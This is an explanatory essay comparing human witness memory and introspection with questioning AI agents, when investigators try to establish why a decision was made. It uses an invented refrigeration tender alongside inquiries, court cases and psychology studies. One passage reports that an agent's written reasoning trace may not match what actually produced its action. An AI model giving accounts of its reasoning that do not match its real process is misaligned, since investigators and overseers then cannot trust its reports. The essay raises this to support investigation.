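# Human testimony and questioned AI agents as sources for why a decision was made

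## What does an inquiry want from a witness, and what is an AI agent instance?

Public inquiries, courts, auditors and accident investigators all investigate why decisions turned out badly. They rely on documents from the time of the decision and on the accounts that participants give afterwards. Those accounts have familiar weaknesses, since people forget and, once they know the outcome, remember their own thinking differently.

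AI agents are computer programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little or no supervision, and they now make some of the decisions that people used to make. An investigator can question the model behind an agent much as one questions a person, and the model will answer fluently, but its answer may have nothing to do with why the agent acted as it did. People and models lose different things over time and make different kinds of mistakes, so an investigator who has learned when to doubt one cannot simply doubt the other in the same way.

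### Three different questions

In Britain a minister sets up a public inquiry and an independent chair runs it. Most inquiries now have powers under the Inquiries Act 2005 to compel testimony and the release of other evidence. Jason Beer KC, whom the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* describes as the country's leading authority on the subject, thinks that inquiries address three questions: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and what can prevent a repeat. The cause may be physical, such as rust in a bridge that collapsed, or it may be somebody's decision. If it was a decision, the inquiry needs to find out what the decider knew at the time and why, knowing that, they chose as they did.

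In an invented case, a food wholesaler needs new refrigeration for its warehouse, gets bids of £400,000, £440,000 and £470,000, and accepts the middle one. Eight months later the new system has broken down twice, and the board asks an outside lawyer to find out why the firm rejected the cheapest bid. The file contains the bids, the award letter and a one-line approval note: "Middle bid preferred on overall value."

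From the file he can learn what happened and most of what the decider could have known. The cheapest contractor wanted three weeks longer than the others, one of its references was lukewarm, and its terms let it pass on increases in refrigerant prices. Papers can prove that information reached someone's desk, but not that the person took it in. He also has no evidence of the reason for the choice. It could have been any one of the three drawbacks, all of them together, or something else.

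The inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war had the same gap. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (Chilcot, 2016) dates the Cabinet's formal decision to invade to 17 March 2003 and establishes a good deal about what Tony Blair, the prime minister, knew. On that day the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee was still advising Blair that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Blair told the inquiry that nobody could have known in advance about the difficulties after the invasion. Chilcot disagreed, because there had been explicit warnings of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and Al Qaida activity before it. On 14 March the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches as specified in a UN resolution, which mattered for the legal case for war. Blair confirmed it the next day. Although the inquiry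 had heard from Blair himself, Chilcot reported that the "precise basis" for Blair's confirmation "is not clear".

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a six-lane highway through a public park in Memphis. The law allowed federal money for such a road only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative route existed, and the Secretary of Transportation approved it without explaining why he thought none did. The government's side later produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The justices called these "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for review based on the papers the Secretary had when he made the decision. Because the "bare record may not disclose the factors that were considered", they said the lower court might have to question the officials themselves. They allowed this with some reluctance,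 since courts usually avoid probing an official's mind. Where officials made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them.

Inquiries usually interview participants to learn reasons that the documents leave out. People write documents to get something approved or done. They don't need to write down a reason that everyone in the room takes for granted, and few will write down one that would look bad on file. Political scientists interview participants for a similar purpose. In *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo value interviews for the access they give to how decisions were made, which a researcher needs when tracing how a cause led to an outcome in a single case. However, inquiries tend to question witnesses late. By the Institute for Government's count, completed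 UK inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average to report, so a witness may be describing a decision made several years earlier.

### Reasons, justifications, mistakes and lies

Suppose a manager chose the bid and tells the lawyer she rejected the cheapest one because of the lukewarm reference. That is a good reason, but the lawyer still has to find out whether it was why she rejected the bid.

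The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative or justifying reason for it, whether or not any minister cares about obesity. But the ministers may have brought in the tax partly because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. That would be a motivating reason, one for which they acted, and it would not weaken the obesity argument. There are also explanatory reasons, which account for an action without necessarily being what the person acted on. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so the killing is explained by his belief that she has, rather than by any infidelity.

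An inquiry that asks for a decision rationale is looking for the considerations that actually led to the decision. A justification is a case that would support the decision, and anyone can build one later from facts the decider never looked at. Chilcot gives an example of an explanation that changed. Before the war, Blair and his foreign secretary spoke of Iraq's "vast stocks" of weapons. After the Iraq Survey Group's findings in October 2004 did not support this, Blair told Parliament that Saddam Hussein had "retained the intent and the capability". Chilcot observed that this was not the explanation for military action that Blair had given beforehand.

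Roughly, a consideration was a cause if the decision would have gone otherwise without it. If the manager would still have rejected the cheapest bid had the reference been glowing, then the reference probably didn't decide the matter, however sincerely she cites it. This test can miss a cause, since the late completion date and the reference might each have been enough to rule out the bid, in which case removing either one changes nothing although both counted. Nobody can run the test on a person, because the afternoon of the decision can't be repeated with a different reference.

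Her answer can also be false in several ways. She may have confused this tender with another. She may be confabulating, which means giving a false account without knowing she has made it up. For example, she might see the reference in the file, infer that it put her off, and mistake the inference for a memory. Or she may be lying because the real reason was a friend at the winning firm. The lawyer hears the same answer in each case but needs a different remedy. An oath or a hostile cross-examination may get a liar to change her answer, but a witness who believes her own account will swear to it without hesitation.

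Documents written at the time are not enough by themselves to establish why a decision was made, either. A note such as "Preferred on overall value" may itself be a justification, written by someone who knew the file would need one.

### Models, instances and agents

Now put a purchasing agent in the manager's place. Here it takes some work even to say who, or what, decided.

An AI agent runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets the numbers in the function, called weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, could count as a single mind. Their list of candidates is useful even to a reader who thinks none of them qualifies. The model itself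 is a poor candidate because it takes part in a great many conversations at once and behaves very differently from one to the next. The hardware is no better, since one conversation may run on a server in New York for one reply and in Texas for the next, while a single processor can handle several conversations in parallel. The run, meaning the model as it works through one conversation, stays unified wherever the computing takes place. Beckmann and Butlin call this a "virtual instance". *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), which discusses selfhood for such systems, describes a similar kind of self that starts with a conversation, "flickers into being" at each exchange and lies dormant in between.

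An investigator needs to know what counts as one AI agent instance, even without settling whether AI agents have minds. An agent instance is one run of a model on one task, with its own instructions, inputs and working text. It can be unclear where one instance ends and another begins, because some systems switch models partway through a conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers treats the whole sequence as one individual, a "thread", whereas Beckmann and Butlin favour counting one instance per model. An inquiry should at least find out which models took part.

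An instance works from its context window, the text that the model can take into account at a given moment. *Context windows*, a developer page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, likens the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. The purchasing agent can compare the three bids because a person or a program put them into its window. Another instance of the same model, summarising sales figures for the same firm, has no access to the bids.

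Researchers disagree about how much an instance carries from one step of a conversation to the next besides text. Beckmann and Butlin report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps. They object that the model also stores intermediate results for every token it has processed and uses them to produce later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, they count 64,000 such connections from earlier tokens to the prediction at the 101st, each carrying 128 numbers. A saved transcript contains none of these numbers, although running the same weights over the same words would produce much the same ones.

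A model becomes part of an agent when a developer gives it the means to act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. They do this through tools such as a browser or a programming environment. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, passes text to it and carries out the actions its output calls for. In each cycle, the model receives its instructions and the material so far, then writes text that works through the problem, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Next it produces an action, such as opening an attachment. The scaffolding performs the action and adds the result to the context window, and the cycle starts again. Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the action, although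 it reads like someone thinking aloud and is therefore the item an investigator is most tempted to rely on.

On a long task, the context window fills up. One remedy is context compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. Another is to divide the job among subagents, which are further instances that the main agent starts. Anthropic says each subagent works in its own separate context and returns only a condensed summary to the main agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*. So a fact can shape a decision without reaching the instance that made it. For example, a subagent might process a four-page reference and pass only the words "some concerns about reliability" to the main agent.

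The transcript may remain afterwards. It contains the instructions, the actions, the tool outputs and, where the system keeps it, the reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete logs by default for an initial period, with timestamps and an identifier for the model, but they accept that privacy concerns and storage costs are reasons against this. They report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

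A good transcript can help an investigator work out what prompted an agent's actions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent system called OpenClaw, describes how to trace each significant action back through the session to determine whether it began with a user's direct instruction, the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, or the agent alone. The origin of some actions remains indeterminate. According to the study, a model's inputs do not fully determine its decisions, so even a complete reconstruction of those inputs "cannot guarantee a unique explanation".

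If a person checks each step as an AI agent works, that person's memory serves as a second record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that this backup is missing when events trigger the agent and nobody watches it work. The only record of the reasoning is then whatever the surrounding software captured.

### The rejected bid in two versions

In the first version of the wholesaler's case, the manager read the bids over two days, asked a couple of colleagues for their opinions and chose a winner. In the second, the purchasing agent was told to compare the bids and award the contract. It started three subagents. One compared prices and contract terms, one checked references and accounts, and one looked at completion dates and technical specifications. Each subagent returned a short summary and ended when its task was done. The main agent's run ended once it had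 produced the award letter and the same one-line approval note. No employee read the bids. Eight months later, the lawyer can consult the following.

| | A manager decided | An agent decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal papers | The three bids, the award letter, the approval note | The same |
| The decider's instructions | The purchasing policy, plus whatever her boss told her in person | The exact text of the agent's instructions, if the firm kept it |
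| Working notes | E-mails, a notebook, perhaps a marked-up spreadsheet | The transcript, if anyone stored it, with the reasoning trace if the system kept that too |
| Helpers | The colleagues she asked | The three summaries, if the main transcript survives; the subagents' own transcripts, if the system stored them separately |
| The decider | The manager, who has done eight months of other work since | No running instance; the model, if the provider still offers it, which the lawyer can question with or without the transcript |
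| Other people | Her boss, the bidders | The employee who set up the agent, the bidders |

Most of the entries for the agent are conditional, and somebody decided whether those conditions would be met long before the plant broke down, probably without thinking of an inquiry. Under a 30-day default, the provider would have deleted its copy of the transcript about seven months before the lawyer started work. Unless the wholesaler kept a copy, the lawyer has only the formal papers and a model that can read them, as he can, and suggest why a buyer might have rejected the cheapest bid.

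## How well do people remember why they decided?

The wholesaler's manager has to explain her choice eight months later, knowing that the refrigeration broke down. Psychologists have measured how time and knowledge of the outcome affect memory, but mostly memory for simpler things than reasons. Their volunteers tried to recall lists of syllables, where they were when they heard some piece of news, or what odds they had once given to an event. Experimenters can check these memories against a record of the original, but no such record exists for a reason, so applying the results to the manager takes some judgment.

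### How fast forgetting goes

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, made the classic measurements of forgetting around 1880, using only himself as a subject. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables by reciting them at a fixed rhythm until he had each row right, then relearned them 20 minutes to 31 days later. He measured how much time he saved when relearning. If a set of rows took 25 minutes to learn and 20 to relearn, his "savings" were 20%.

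Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros as the subject, which took him about 70 hours. When relearning lists, Ebbinghaus had saved 58% of the original effort after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Dros saved 47%, 32% and 4%. His 31-day figure is unusually low, since two subjects in an earlier German replication still saved 26% and 20% after that interval. Dros had learned all his 31-day lists near the start, when he was learning fastest. Correcting for that raises his 4% to about 14%, which is still low.

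All four curves fall steeply and then flatten. Ebbinghaus summarised his own in a formula, Q = 1.84 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84), where Q is savings as a fraction, t is the time since learning in minutes and the logarithm is to base 10. For eight months it gives about 18%, slightly below the 21% he measured at one month. Eight months is far beyond his data, and he offered the formula only as shorthand for his own results. The manager will also remember a supplier's reference better than a nonsense syllable, because it means something to her. Still, if her forgetting roughly followed this curve, most of the loss came in the first days and weeks, before anyone thought of an inquiry, and she would lose much less than that if the lawyer waited a few more months.

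### Vivid, confident and wrong

Some memories seem not to follow the curve. Many people can describe in detail how they heard about a public disaster decades ago, and psychologists call these flashbulb memories. Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch tested such memories after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The next morning, first-year college students wrote down how they had heard the news and answered questions about where they were and what they were doing, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*

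One of them, R.T., is the opening example in The New Yorker's *You Have No Idea What Happened*. Two and a half years after the explosion, she was certain that she had been watching television with her roommate when the news flash came on, and that she had raced upstairs to tell a friend and then called her parents. But the day after the explosion, she had written that she was in her religion class when some people walked in, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Where were you when the Challenger exploded*. Harsch and Fivush, in *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales*, found that students thought their later, less accurate accounts gave the gist of the experience best and matched the pictures in their minds, so a witness may trust her memory over what she wrote at the time.

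Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015), in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, followed such memories for longer. They began surveying people in several American cities on 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, and surveyed them again in August 2002, 2004 and 2011. All four surveys were completed by 202 people. Six questions were about their own circumstances: how they heard, where they were, what they were doing, what they had been doing just before, how they felt and whom they first spoke to. A later answer scored 1 if it matched the person's answer in the first survey and 0 if it didn't.

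After 11 months the average score was 0.63, meaning that on average more than two of the six answers had changed. The score had fallen by another 0.07 at three years and changed little after that. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the first survey recorded memories that were already several days old.

Average confidence hardly fell, staying above 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 throughout. Among the 92 people who rated their confidence in the last survey, the correlation between confidence and consistency was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A lawyer with two such witnesses would do about as well by choosing one at random as by believing the more confident one.

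The manager's tender was a more ordinary event than the September 11 attacks, so her confidence may be a better guide to how reliable her memory is. Hirst and colleagues describe an experiment by Talarico and Rubin, who asked people the day after the attacks to record how they had heard the news, along with another important event from the past week. Over the next 32 weeks, the two memories lost consistency at similar rates. Confidence in the ordinary memory also fell, but confidence in the memory of the attacks stayed high. If the manager says she isn't sure why she rejected the cheapest bid, the lawyer has some reason to believe her. A minister who remembers deciding on a war is more like the people remembering September 11, and may stay confident even if the memory has changed.

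Participants also tended to repeat their mistakes. One of Hirst's participants first reported that she was making breakfast in the kitchen when she heard the news. Eleven months later she said she had been folding laundry in her dorm room, and in the next two surveys she said she had been ironing there. In the final survey, 43% of the inconsistent answers repeated an inconsistent answer from seven years before. A witness who tells the board, the lawyer and a court the same story may therefore be repeating an early mistake.

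Memory for public facts improved when something corrected it. In the first week, 90% of the 202 respondents knew where President Bush had been during the attack, but a year later only 60% did. By August 2004 the figure was back to 85%, three months after the release of the film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which showed footage of him there at length. The woman who remembered doing laundry when she had been making breakfast had no such source to correct her.

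Similarly, the manager can use her file to correct her memory of prices, dates and the wording of the reference, but not her memory of what she was thinking. An inquiry that finds a witness reliable on everything it can check should be cautious about assuming that she is equally reliable about her reasons, especially if she has just reread the papers.

### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to remember having expected it more than they did. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the best-known experiments in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one test, described in the online essay *Hindsight bias*, students read about a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with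 or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, and a fifth group served as the comparison. The students then said how likely they would have thought each outcome beforehand.

Fischhoff found that people who were told an outcome judged it more likely to have happened, whether or not the report was true. Being told the outcome also changed which facts in the account they thought relevant. This second effect is at least as serious a problem for an inquiry into reasons, because a person explaining a decision is largely saying which facts mattered. In further experiments, people overestimated both what they would have known without being told the outcome and what others had known. The wholesaler's board should watch for this last error in its own judgments.

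These volunteers were judging other people's history, whereas Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked people to remember their own forecasts, which is closer to what a witness does. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, students at two Israeli universities estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The students were not warned that there would be a second round. After the trips, the researchers asked them to repeat their original estimates or, if they had forgotten them, to give the ones they would have made at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

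About three-quarters of the people who tried to recall their forecasts mostly remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened. This bias appeared in 67% of those who tried after two weeks and 84% of those who tried after three to six months, although the difference is only borderline statistically significant. The opposite error, remembering lower odds for events that hadn't happened, was much weaker. Only 57% showed it, which could easily be chance.

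Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers. For events people believed had happened, the remembered probability was roughly 54 plus 0.37 times the original, both in percentage points. A student who had given an event a 20% chance would typically remember giving it about 61%. For events people believed had not happened, the line was 7 plus 0.63 times the original, so a student who had said 20% would typically remember saying about 20%.

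Only 23 to 41 people in each group completed the second round, and many who made forecasts never did. Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the bias when they repeated his second experiment with 890 people, whereas Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original has low replicability. A lawyer would be rash to use the 61% figure to correct a witness's testimony.

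If the manager errs as the students did, she'll remember thinking the breakdown was more likely than she actually did, and perhaps recall doubts about the winning contractor that she never had. A sincere witness could incriminate herself this way. Self-interest can have the opposite effect, as it may have done when Blair told the Iraq inquiry that nobody could have foreseen the troubles after the invasion.

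### John Dean and the tapes

John Dean, formerly counsel to President Nixon, had much more at stake than volunteers in experiments do. In June 1973 he testified to the Senate committee on Watergate, the burglary of Democratic Party offices that the White House had tried to cover up. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings. He had no diary, so he had used newspaper cuttings to work out what he had been doing when each story appeared. Soon afterwards the committee discovered that Nixon had secretly taped everything said in the Oval Office. Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's account of two meetings with transcripts of the tapes.

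The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before the testimony, which is nearly the same interval as for the manager's tender. That day a grand jury had indicted only seven men, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down and told him that Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, had kept Nixon informed. According to Dean, Nixon praised his work and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean said he had declined the credit and warned that the matter might still unravel.

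Neisser found almost none of this in the transcript. Nixon did praise Dean later in the meeting for "putting your fingers in the leaks", a striking phrase that Dean did not recall. Dean also gave no warning, and predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down", at least before the election. By the time he testified, a great deal had gone wrong, and he remembered having foreseen it. We would expect this change from hindsight bias, but Neisser also blames Dean's vanity and allows that this particular change may have been deliberate. Neisser thinks Dean was describing the meeting as it should have gone.

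Pressing Dean for detail was of limited help. When Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, Dean admitted that he couldn't recall it and that Nixon's pleasure about Liddy was his own inference. But as Baker kept asking for the exact language, Dean began to supply it. He insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript of their conversation.

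Dean's account of the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, was much more accurate. He had spent about an hour giving Nixon a report he had prepared on the cover-up, and he later recalled the gist of that hour correctly. He remembered nearly word for word his remark about a cancer on the presidency, which he had planned in advance and used more than once. But he almost completely forgot the rest of the meeting, after Haldeman joined them. Nixon repeatedly offered during the 21 March meeting to find a million dollars for the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean placed these offers in a meeting eight days earlier, and said he could "very vividly" recall Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman. The transcript of the earlier meeting contains no such offer.

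Yet Dean was right about what mattered most to the committee. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay to keep it going. Neisser argued that Dean had picked out what many conversations had in common and then attributed it to particular ones. He called such memories "repisodic", because what feels like a memory of one episode represents repeated ones. Neisser only guessed at how typical Dean was, and thought a less self-centred man might have done better. He also had transcripts of only two meetings, and the White House itself had prepared them.

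If the manager's memory works like this, she'll be a better witness to how the firm usually chose contractors than to how it chose this one. She might say that she never takes a low bid from a contractor with a lukewarm reference. The lawyer could check that against other tenders, and it may well be true. But he would still have to find out whether she followed her habit this time, and she might sincerely remember doing so when she had not.

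Dean could also tell investigators things that were not on any tape. Most of the conversations he described took place outside the Oval Office, and as far as Neisser knew, nobody had recorded them. He could add to the recorded conversations too. In his memoirs he said that a colleague, Richard Moore, had compared the affair to a growing tumour the day before the March meeting, and that he had liked the image and decided to use it. The tape includes the phrase, but only Dean or Moore could have told anyone where it came from.

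### Witnesses who share a story

Witnesses in an organisation have usually talked to one another before an inquiry reaches them. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes how reminiscing within a family shapes and connects its members' memories, so much that twins may dispute which of them had an experience. Colleagues at the wholesaler who discussed the tender after the second breakdown might likewise settle on the reference as the reason for their decision, and even disagree about who first raised it.

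Hirst and colleagues asked people how much they had talked about the attacks, though they did not test whether people's accounts grew more alike. Those who had talked more knew slightly more of the public facts ten years later. They were no more consistent about their own circumstances, but they were slightly more confident about them in the first three years. So conversation may improve a group's knowledge of what happened while making each member more confident in a doubtful memory of her own part in it. If three colleagues agree about a reason, the lawyer can count their accounts as three pieces of evidence only if they reached it separately.

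The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 produced an agreed story of this kind among very senior people. President Kennedy secretly recorded the meetings in which his advisers, known as the ExComm, discussed what to do about Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Scholars have had access to the recordings since 1997 (Schwarz, 2013, *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*). Before then, they relied heavily on participants' memoirs and statements to the press.

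The journalist Fred Kaplan, interviewed in WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories*, traces the basic story of the Cuban missile crisis to an article the columnist Stewart Alsop published shortly afterwards. Alsop's sources were White House aides whom Kennedy had authorised to brief him. In their version, the two sides stood "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets gave way. But Kennedy had also privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kaplan says that on the White House tapes, only Kennedy wanted this trade, while everybody else in the room wanted to bomb the missiles in Cuba.

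Sheldon Stern, who was historian at the Kennedy Library for 23 years, compared the recordings with the participants' accounts. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, portrayed himself in his memoir *Thirteen Days* as one of the doves. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, Stern finds that he was consistently a hardliner on the tapes and opposed a naval blockade because he preferred air strikes.

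Forgetting can't explain much of this. A man may forget which day he said something, but he is less likely to forget which side he took for most of two weeks, and those who knew about the Turkish missiles had agreed to keep quiet about them. The case is therefore weak evidence about memory, but it is much better evidence of how little agreement between witnesses can prove, since several well-placed witnesses gave accounts that seemed to confirm one another but had a common source in the White House. The story has also continued to circulate since the tapes were released. In *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stern complains that Caro, an eminent biographer of Lyndon Johnson, repeated myths that Stern had debunked years earlier.

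Some witnesses helped correct the record. Kaplan told WNYC Studios that in 1982 several of Kennedy's advisers, including McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, admitted in *Time* magazine that the accepted story was false. Scholars could not check it against the recordings until 15 years later.

The tapes have also needed some care. According to History News Network, in 2003 Philip Zelikow, then director of the Miller Center, announced a website where outside scholars could amend the published transcripts. Even a perfect transcript would contain only what people said in the room. It could establish that Robert Kennedy argued for air strikes, but it would include only the reasons he gave to the people he was trying to persuade.

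## Do people know their own reasons in the first place?

The manager may forget why she rejected the cheapest bid, but she may also have been wrong about her reason when she made the decision. If the order in which she read the bids swayed her without her noticing, she couldn't give the real reason even if she remembered the decision perfectly.

Psychologists study this kind of error by changing one thing about a choice for some participants and not for others. If the two groups choose differently, the experimenters know that the change had an effect. They then ask the participants for their reasons and check whether they mention the change. Nobody can run this test on the manager alone, but psychologists can run it on a group of people. Researchers have since used it on language models, and *Self-Interpretability* (2025) proposes "just asking" the models as one way to learn what drives their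 decisions.

### Causes that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

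In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and then did a word-association task that asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave a pair as a reason for an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

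Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer questions about their own reasons by judging which causes are plausible. A mother's choice of detergent, unlike the word "moon", is a plausible reason for thinking of Tide. If they were right, an outsider should be able to explain a person's reasons equally well.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by having women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. Some versions of the file mentioned that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The women rated her and said how much each of these five factors had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen any file, guessed how such factors would influence their own judgements.

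For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the correlation with the real effects was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. The readers' correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility, and the outsiders did about as badly on these three ratings. The readers and the outsiders gave very similar answers on all four ratings. The exact figures deserve little weight because each correlation compares group averages for only five factors.

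Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The wholesaler's lawyer could use the same standard. If the manager says the lukewarm reference decided the matter, and a buyer from another firm guesses the same from the file, the manager may be guessing too. She may still be right, but the lawyer could have got the same answer from the buyer.

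### Explaining a choice nobody made

Comparing groups can't identify which individuals a cause affected. About one student in ten would have given the expected word anyway, and some of those students may have explained their answer correctly.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a way to know what caused a person's choice by studying patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In these patients, an image on the far left of the visual field reaches only the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand but usually can't produce speech. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and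 that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had not received the image of the snow. His case is good evidence that a person can confabulate fluently, but the surgery makes it a poor guide to how often other people do.

For years, few researchers studied the question in healthy people. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody was running an experimental programme to follow up Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article, and they offered their own method as a remedy.

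In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, he used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected.

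Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Including everyone who later showed any sign of having noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Most of the time, then, people were explaining a choice they hadn't made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had. Others revealed their original reason, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations as emotional, detailed and certain as the others.

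Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too polite to say so. The effect also extends beyond faces. In an experiment reported by Hall (2010), shoppers tasted or smelled two products, then sampled what they thought was their favourite again after the two had been secretly switched. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

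The manager spent two days on the bids, and she would surely object if the lawyer congratulated her on choosing the most expensive one. She might not object if he mixed up which contractor had wanted the extra three weeks, though nobody has tested that. The main lesson of choice blindness for the lawyer is that a detailed and confident explanation may sound the same whether or not it is true. It doesn't prove that people's explanations of their real choices are false.

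### When people do know

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, although they were poor at predicting which influences would affect people. They discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to sway shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the reasons people gave may sometimes have mattered more than the influence being tested.

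Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raised a more damaging objection, which a commentary on their article sets out. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, switching to each new pair if it was as good as the last. Since the pairs were identical, this rule would usually have led them to choose the right-most pair. Position itself would have had no influence, and a shopper who denied its influence would have been correct.

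But the shoppers didn't report such a rule either. The commentary suggests that the experiment invited confabulation, because identical stockings gave people no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they offered had to be wrong. This tests self-knowledge under poor conditions, like testing colour vision in dim light. The argument is a fair defence of people who have clear reasons, but it is less reassuring about the tender, because the commentary also counts hard cases, where real reasons don't settle the matter, as poor conditions. Choosing between three acceptable bids with different drawbacks may well be a hard case.

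People reported their own reasons much more accurately in a study that gave them better conditions for doing so. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers calculated from each person's choices how much weight that person had given to each attribute, then asked what weights the person believed they had used.

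Across the nine attributes, the average correlation between a person's stated and calculated weights was 0.80 in one version and 0.86 in another. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. In a third experiment, which used real films instead of imaginary homes, the average correlation was 0.57. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that weights measured in two different ways typically had correlations between 0.40 and 0.70 in earlier research.

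Morris's team also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each person's choices to an outsider, whom they paid to work out the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices still did better, and their reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the calculated weights as the outsiders' estimates did. The team had also asked 147 specialists in decision-making to predict the correlation for the homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

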